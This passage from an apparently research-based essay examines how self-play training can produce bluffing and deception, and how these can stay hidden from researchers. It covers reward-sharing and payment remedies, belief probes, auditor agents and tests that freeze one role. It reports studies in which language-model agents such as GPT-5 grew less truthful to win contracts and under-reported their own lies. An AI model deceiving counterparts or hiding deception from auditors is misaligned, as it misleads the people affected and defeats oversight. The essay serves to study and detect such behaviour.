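Here c is the reward each agent gets when both guess correctly. When c is less than 1, the sender gets more reward by lying, and Ohsawa shows that ordinary self-play pushes it towards false messages. If each agent instead received the sum of both agents' rewards, the sender would get more by being honest whenever c is positive.

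Ohsawa's calculation assumes that the receiver keeps trusting the sender. A copy trained against a sender that always lied could reverse each message and recover the bit. Self-play might therefore end with random messages that carry no information, and the sender's knowledge would still go unused.

The agent that might be deceived has to share the reward too, since a reward shared only among hiders gives them no reason to be honest with seekers. Shared rewards are therefore an option only in tasks where developers don't need the agents to compete.

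### Paying for reports that others can check

Ohsawa's Truthful Self-Play keeps the agents' rewards separate but adds transfers of reward between them, based on comparing each agent's message with what the other agent then does. In the one-bit game, if the sender's message doesn't match the receiver's guess, the sender loses β and the receiver gains β, so the transfers sum to zero.

A lie gains 1 − c when the receiver hasn't seen the bit, which happens with probability 1 − λ. When the receiver has seen it, the receiver guesses correctly whatever the message was, and the lie costs β. Honesty is therefore better when

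λβ > (1 − λ)(1 − c)

With c = 1/2, the payment must exceed 0.5 if the receiver sees the bit half the time, and 4.5 if it sees the bit a tenth of the time. If the receiver never sees the bit, no payment is large enough, because a receiver who believes a lie acts as if it were true. Player 2 in the betting game is in this position, so its calls and folds can't verify a bet.

In larger tasks, the program checks how probable the other agent's action would be if the message were true. Shared weights help because the program can run the message through the same policy that produced the action.

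Ohsawa tested the method on a communication network called IC3Net. In one task, predators searched a grid for prey, and those that found it split the reward, so a predator could gain by sending the others the wrong way. With three predators, the average score improved from −1.03 under ordinary self-play to −0.69, and Ohsawa reports that the payments led agents to send truthful messages. Average scores also improved in the other predator task, three traffic tasks and two *StarCraft* tasks. But each condition had only three runs, and in several tasks the gain was small compared with the variation between runs.

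### Rewarding an agent for revealing its goal

Developers can also reward an agent for making its private information easy to infer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals is worth reaching. Bob has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice's training objective is

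expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The second term measures how much her actions reveal about her goal, and is zero if she acts the same way whatever her goal is. Training rewards her for revealing the goal if β is positive and for hiding it if β is negative.

On a small grid with the goals in the two top corners, an Alice rewarded for revealing her goal moved sideways towards it at once. An Alice rewarded for hiding it went up first and turned as late as she could without taking a longer route. Bob, who trained afterwards against a fixed Alice, took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it. In a second game, hiding the goal required a detour to fetch a master key that opened both doors. Alice learned to take this detour in about half of the training runs. A Bob who trained against her in those runs reached the goal first, or tied, in far fewer than half of the games,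 compared with nearly all of them when she took the shortest route.

The same measure can be applied to the betting game.

| Player 1's policy | Information a bet or check gives about the card |
|---|---|
| Bet only with High | 1 bit |
| Equilibrium | 0.46 bits |
| Bet with every card | 0 bits |
| Bet only with Low | 1 bit |

A penalty on information pushes player 1 towards betting every hand, which leaves player 2's belief at 1/2. This conceals the card without making player 2 more confident in the wrong one. A bonus for information makes bluffing less attractive, but it has to be large. If player 2 folds to every bet, bluffing with every Low card raises player 1's average payoff from 0 to 1, so the bonus must exceed 1 per bit to outweigh that gain.

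The last row of the table is a problem for the bonus, because a player who bets only with Low is as informative as an honest one. If the opponent still takes bets as a sign of High and folds, this player collects the full bonus and also wins every hand. A copy would soon learn to call, but a newcomer might not. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their measure gives an upper bound on what Bob can infer, and he may be unable to decode everything Alice reveals.

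### Giving the actors each other's information

Information stops being hidden only if the potential victim's actor receives it during play. When player 2 sees the card, every bluff loses 2, so player 1 stops bluffing. Long and colleagues note that when the players' information overlaps, the game becomes one of perfect information with chance events. Any facts that remain unknown are unknown to both players.

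Showing player 2 a random 70% of cards would be enough to make bluffing unprofitable if player 1 couldn't predict which ones, because the Suphx calculation also applies to spot checks after training. In longer games, agents might need to share memory as well as observations, because a hider's memory may contain a plan that its current position doesn't reveal. The program would also have to pass on this information directly, because an agent that could choose what to send could send something false.

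This remedy is of little use in poker, which depends on hidden cards, or against people and outside programs that don't share their information. Agents that had always seen each other's cards would also have no practice against bluffs.

Each successful change removes a condition that bluffing depends on. Player 1 bluffs when player 2 can't see the card, when player 2's mistakes raise player 1's reward, and when player 1's method of choosing moves accounts for both. Shared observations change what the actor knows, shared rewards and payments change what it gains from the other player's mistakes, and full-information planning keeps it from assigning any value to hiding information. A centralized critic used only to score an actor's moves leaves all three conditions in place.

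## Can these setups hide deception from the people studying it?

Self-play can hide deception from researchers who look only at scores or average beliefs, because one side's progress offsets the other's. But in self-play a single program deals the cards and runs both players, so it can save exactly what information each side had at every move.

### Scores that stay flat

In the betting game, a network that alternates seats against its own copy averages a payoff of 0 whatever it does. Reporting the seats separately doesn't always reveal bluffing either, because if player 2 makes its best reply, player 1 averages 0 whether it always bluffs or never does.

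The table compares that result with player 1's average winnings against three fixed opponents.

| Player 1's policy | Own copy, alternating seats | Player 2 always folds | Player 2 calls 2/3 of bets | Player 2 always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Bluffs with a third of its Low cards | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always bluffs | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Researchers can't learn anything from scores against a player 2 at equilibrium, which calls two-thirds of bets, because all three policies win 1/3 against it. An opponent that always folds is far more useful, because player 1's average winnings against it equal player 1's bluffing rate. Larger games rarely have such a simple measure.

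*PyTAG* (2024), which trains agents on tabletop games, reports self-play win rates close to 50% in most games and notes that these rates show little about how the agents are improving. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell almost to zero as the agents got better, because games between good players end in draws. Aitchison and colleagues raise the same problem for Rescue the General, so they also tested their agents against opponents from other runs.

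An agent's win rate against its training partner can also stay flat while the agent gets much worse against another opponent. In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), two agents with separate networks compete to colour tiles on a board that both can see. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%, though its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50% throughout. Singh attributes the drop to each agent specialising in beating the other. Replacing the partner with a random player in a fifth of training games brought the win rate against random play to 77.1%, averaged over ten runs. Neither agent has anything to hide in this game, so the result isn't evidence about deception, only about scores.

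A self-play score mixes the skill of the deceiver with the skill of the detector. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten language models separately on each side of several hidden-role games, including Resistance, in which secret spies try to sabotage their team's missions. GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B had similar ratings as spies, 1076 and 1050. But when one model filled every seat, GPT-5-mini's spies won 33% of games and Qwen2.5-3B's won all of them. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing against spies and Qwen2.5-3B was the worst, so self-play alone would make Qwen2.5-3B look like a far better deceiver.

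### When average beliefs look healthy

Measuring what player 2 believes avoids this problem, but an average belief can hide bluffs too. Take the 18 hands at equilibrium from earlier. In each of the 3 bluffed hands, player 2 gives High a probability of 3/4 when the card is Low, an error of +3/4. In each of the 9 hands where player 1 bets with High, player 2 gives the same probability when it should be 1, an error of −1/4. The 6 checks produce no error. The total is

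3 × 3/4 − 9 × 1/4 = 0

It would be zero at any other bluffing rate as well, provided player 2 updates correctly.

The average probability that player 2 gives to the *actual* card is more informative. It equals 1/(1 + b), where b is the bluffing rate, so it falls from 1 with no bluffing to 3/4 at equilibrium and 1/2 when player 1 bets every hand. But it never drops below the 1/2 that player 2 started with, so a researcher who used that starting point as the baseline would never find player 2 worse informed. An average of 3/4 can also arise without deception, for example if player 2 saw the card in half of all hands and learned nothing in the others.

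He and colleagues' results for Werewolves show how this could happen in conversation. They replayed games with the discussion removed. Ordinary villagers voted for a werewolf 53% of the time with discussion and 40% without it, about what random voting would give. So talking helped the villagers on average, even though the werewolves could lie. To find out whether particular lies worked, researchers would have to look at the votes that followed them.

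### Conventions that outsiders misread

Copies can also confuse researchers without deceiving anyone. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) trained agents on a tiny version of Hanabi 30 times from different starting points and found that separate runs could settle on incompatible conventions.

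Suppose that in one Hanabi training run a hint about red comes to mean "play your newest card", and in another it comes to mean "discard your newest card". If an agent from the first run gives this hint to an agent from the second, the second discards a card it should have played. The hint has caused a false belief, much as a lie would. We can rule out deception in Hanabi because the players share a score, so the agent that gave the hint loses as much as its partner. We can't use that reasoning in poker, where any mistake by player 2 benefits player 1, including one caused by mismatched conventions.

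Researchers can at least measure whether signals carry a hidden meaning. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each card played in Hanabi was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. Pairs of human players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted.

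They prove that this gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player has no outside information, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. If the first two conditions hold, a gap in either direction means that the partner's choices carried extra information. It doesn't establish that the two players shared a convention or that one of them misread a signal. A gap of zero doesn't prove that there was no extra information, because an agent that plays only cards it is sure of will have a gap of zero whatever its partner does.

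A negative gap, where plays fail more often than predicted, does not by itself show that signals are misleading, because it can appear among agents that have no reason to mislead. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports such a gap among agents trained to take hints literally. When these agents played their newest card without any hint about it, they failed 13.9 points more often than predicted. Perhaps their partners tended to hint at playable cards, so the lack of a hint suggested that the card was not playable, and the agents had learned to ignore this.

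Human conventions can look just as odd. Experienced players sometimes hint at one card to tell a partner about another, so an observer who took the hint literally would think it concerned the wrong card. After colour hints of this kind, human plays failed 61.3 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted.

Cross-play is the usual way to expose such conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) named the method and proposed it as an easier alternative to testing agents with people. Fukushima and Puphal object that a lower score with new partners shows only that a convention existed, not what it was or where the agents used it. The score is even harder to interpret in a competitive game, where a new opponent might lose because it was deceived, because it misread a convention, or because it plays badly.

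*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviewed cooperation research on agents that can reward one another and found that most of it assumed identical or very similar policies. That leaves open whether an agent competing with the rest of its group could deceive them.

### Two roles in one network

Shared weights could make it harder to detect deception by looking inside the network rather than at its behaviour. A network that plays both seats may develop an internal feature (a pattern of activity) that represents "this bet is weak". It could use that feature as player 1 when bluffing and as player 2 when deciding whether to call, so finding the feature would not reveal which role was using it.

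The idea that these setups can hide deception from the people studying it is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained probes, simple predictors that read a network's internal activity, to recover facts such as an opponent's type or strategy from language models. The probes recovered almost nothing from the early layers and did best in the later-middle ones. So models can represent what a player needs to know to detect a bluff, but the probes don't show whether the same features help a model to bluff.

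Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents new tasks, such as navigation and construction, and found that earlier training helped only modestly. They concluded that much of what the agents had learned was "entangled and hard to fine-tune". This conclusion fits the hypothesis, but they inferred it from how fast the agents learned the new tasks and didn't identify any feature that both roles use.

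Researchers can test this hypothesis because the program runs the network separately for each player. They could switch off a feature only while the network plays player 1 and check whether the bluffing rate changes, then switch it off only for player 2 and check the calling rate. If both rates change, both roles probably depend on the feature. Researchers would also need to switch off unrelated features for comparison, since damage to any part of a network can change how it plays.

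### Records of both sides' private information

The case for self-play as a research tool is at least as good as the case against it. Kummer could tell that the female baboon was hiding something only because he was watching from a cliff. Self-play can give researchers an equivalent view, because the program can record every move in millions of games.

Sokota and colleagues already use such records to train part of Ataraxos, their Stratego program. After the program had finished learning to play, they had it play more games against itself and trained a separate belief network on those games. At each position, the belief network receives only what one player knows and predicts the identity of each hidden enemy piece. The training program then compares the predictions with the pieces' recorded identities.

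The network predicts the pieces one at a time, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. For instance, if it has already predicted that one piece is the 10, no other piece can be the 10. Sokota and colleagues also switched off random parts of the network during training, to help it handle the unfamiliar positions that arise against people.

Ataraxos uses its belief network to choose moves, but the network could also help researchers find bluffs. A comparison version instead used beliefs calculated as if the opponent moved at random. These beliefs still reflect the rules, so a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb, but they don't take into account why it moved. Ataraxos's rating was 2218 with the trained network and 2148 with the simpler beliefs, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

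Researchers could compare the trained network's beliefs with the simpler beliefs on the same game. When an unrevealed Scout chases an 8, the trained network should assign a higher probability to the piece being strong, while the simpler beliefs should hardly change. If the trained network then gives Scout a lower probability than the simpler beliefs do, the move misled an observer who knows how Ataraxos plays. Counting such moves over thousands of games would give a rate of bluffing, which the selected examples from DeepNash's games could not.

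This would measure what a well-trained reader should infer, which may differ from what the actual opponent believed. A person who had never seen a Scout chase an 8 might be fooled more easily than the network, or might not notice the chase at all.

### An auditor that sees the private profiles

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as an outside observer. In its simulation, two bidding agents compete for a client's contract, each with a private profile of its real skills, costs and deadlines. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly offer both, because one would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but would charge at least $6,500.

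The client sees only what the bidders say. A separate audit agent compares each statement with the bidder's private profile and lists any discrepancies, but takes no part in the bidding. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. On a sample of 50 sessions, its judgments of which turns were deceptive agreed closely with those of two human experts (kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

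After a session, a bidder could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions. The table shows how this affected GPT-5 when nobody had told it that it was allowed to deceive.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 94% | 98% |
| Turns with a falsehood | 64% | 78% |

From the win rate alone, GPT-5 would seem to have become a better bidder. Only the auditor's records show that it had also become less truthful. Even in those records, the share of sessions containing a falsehood reveals little of the change, because nearly every session contained one from the start.

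These agents revised their written instructions while their weights stayed fixed, so the study doesn't show what self-play training would do. But its auditing method would also work on agents trained through self-play, since it needs only a record of what each agent knew.

Asking the agents would have been less reliable. When bidders encouraged to deceive later assessed their own statements, they missed about 30% of the deceptive ones. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) similarly criticises WOLF, a test based on the game Werewolf. WOLF found that werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, but it relied on speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest.

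The auditor in Ying and colleagues' study checks for false statements, though, not false beliefs. It would count a lie that the client ignored and miss a true statement that gave the wrong impression. In the betting game it would find nothing, because a bet isn't a statement.

*MafiaScope* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs. It asks language models playing Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, what they think of the other players, and scores the answers against the real roles. The questions never enter the models' record of the game, so they don't affect play. It found players who were confidently wrong about someone's role, which the final result of a game wouldn't reveal. It also found players whose votes didn't match their answers, so models don't always act on the beliefs they state.

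### How to test for hidden deception

A practical test would combine these records with new opponents and some changes to training. The first step is to label the bluffs, which in the betting game are all the bets made with a Low card. In larger games, researchers could rerun the network with different private information and check whether its original move was more typical of a stronger hand or another role. The network that Aitchison and colleagues used for Rescue the General makes this easy, because it records what a player would have done in each of the other roles.

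**Comparing beliefs in bluffed and honest hands.** At equilibrium, a separate predictor of player 2's beliefs, like the one proposed earlier, should put the probability of High at 3/4 after both bluffs and honest bets. Equal figures above 1/2 would mean that bluffs mislead player 2, which can't tell them apart from honest bets. A lower figure after bluffs would mean that something reveals them, such as the slow bets described earlier. A figure that stayed at 1/2 after every bet would point to concealment alone. None of these results would show that bluffing increases player 1's payoff, or that training favoured it for that reason.

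Researchers should also test the policy against outside opponents, including agents from other training runs and some simple fixed players, such as one that always folds. If bluffs mislead outsiders much more than they mislead copies, the copies have probably learned to discount a habit that the policy still has. But if outsiders also badly misread honest hands, a mismatched convention is more likely the cause. If outsiders and copies are equally misled, the bluff depends on the rules of the game and not on a private code. An equilibrium bluffer would produce this same result, so finding no difference is not evidence of honesty. Researchers should use many runs, because two runs may arrive at the same convention by chance.

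**Researchers can freeze one role and train the other.** With a shared network, they keep an old copy of the weights for the frozen role and train a new copy for the other. Suppose player 1 bluffs with 60% of its Low cards, and player 2 calls two-thirds of bets and loses 1/3 per hand. If researchers freeze player 1 and retrain player 2, player 2 should learn to call every time and lose only 1/5 per hand. That improvement would show that the original player 2 had not fully adapted to the bluffs. If player 2 didn't improve, either player 1 was already bluffing at the equilibrium rate or the retraining had failed.

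If player 2 is frozen and calls half of all bets, an honest player 1 wins 1/4 per hand and one that always bluffs wins 1/2, so training should teach player 1 to bluff every time. That result would show that the network can learn to bluff when bluffing wins more, but not that it does so in ordinary self-play, where player 2 can learn to call.

Saved copies can also show that both sides have improved even though the win rate between current copies has stayed flat. This is the case if the latest werewolves beat the earliest villagers more often than the earliest werewolves did, and the latest villagers are better at catching the earliest werewolves than the earliest villagers were.

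Researchers can measure what bluffing is worth by forbidding player 1 to bluff, retraining player 2 against this honest policy, and seeing how much player 1's winnings fall. Player 2 learns to fold to every bet, and player 1's winnings fall from 1/3 per hand to 0, so bluffing is worth 1/3 per hand. Without the retraining, player 2 goes on calling two-thirds of bets, the honest player 1 still wins 1/3, and bluffing seems to be worth nothing.

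Fukushima and Puphal's experiments suggest two more precautions. They prevented Hanabi agents from playing cards in situations where conventions seemed to matter, and compared the drop in score with the drop from blocking the same number of plays at random, since any interference can lower a score. A ban on bluffing needs a similar control. They also found that blocking a single situation lowered the score only slightly, because the agents conveyed some of the same meaning in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, although the separate drops added up to only 0.77. An agent banned from bluffing in one way might likewise find another, so researchers would need to measure its opponents' beliefs again after the ban.
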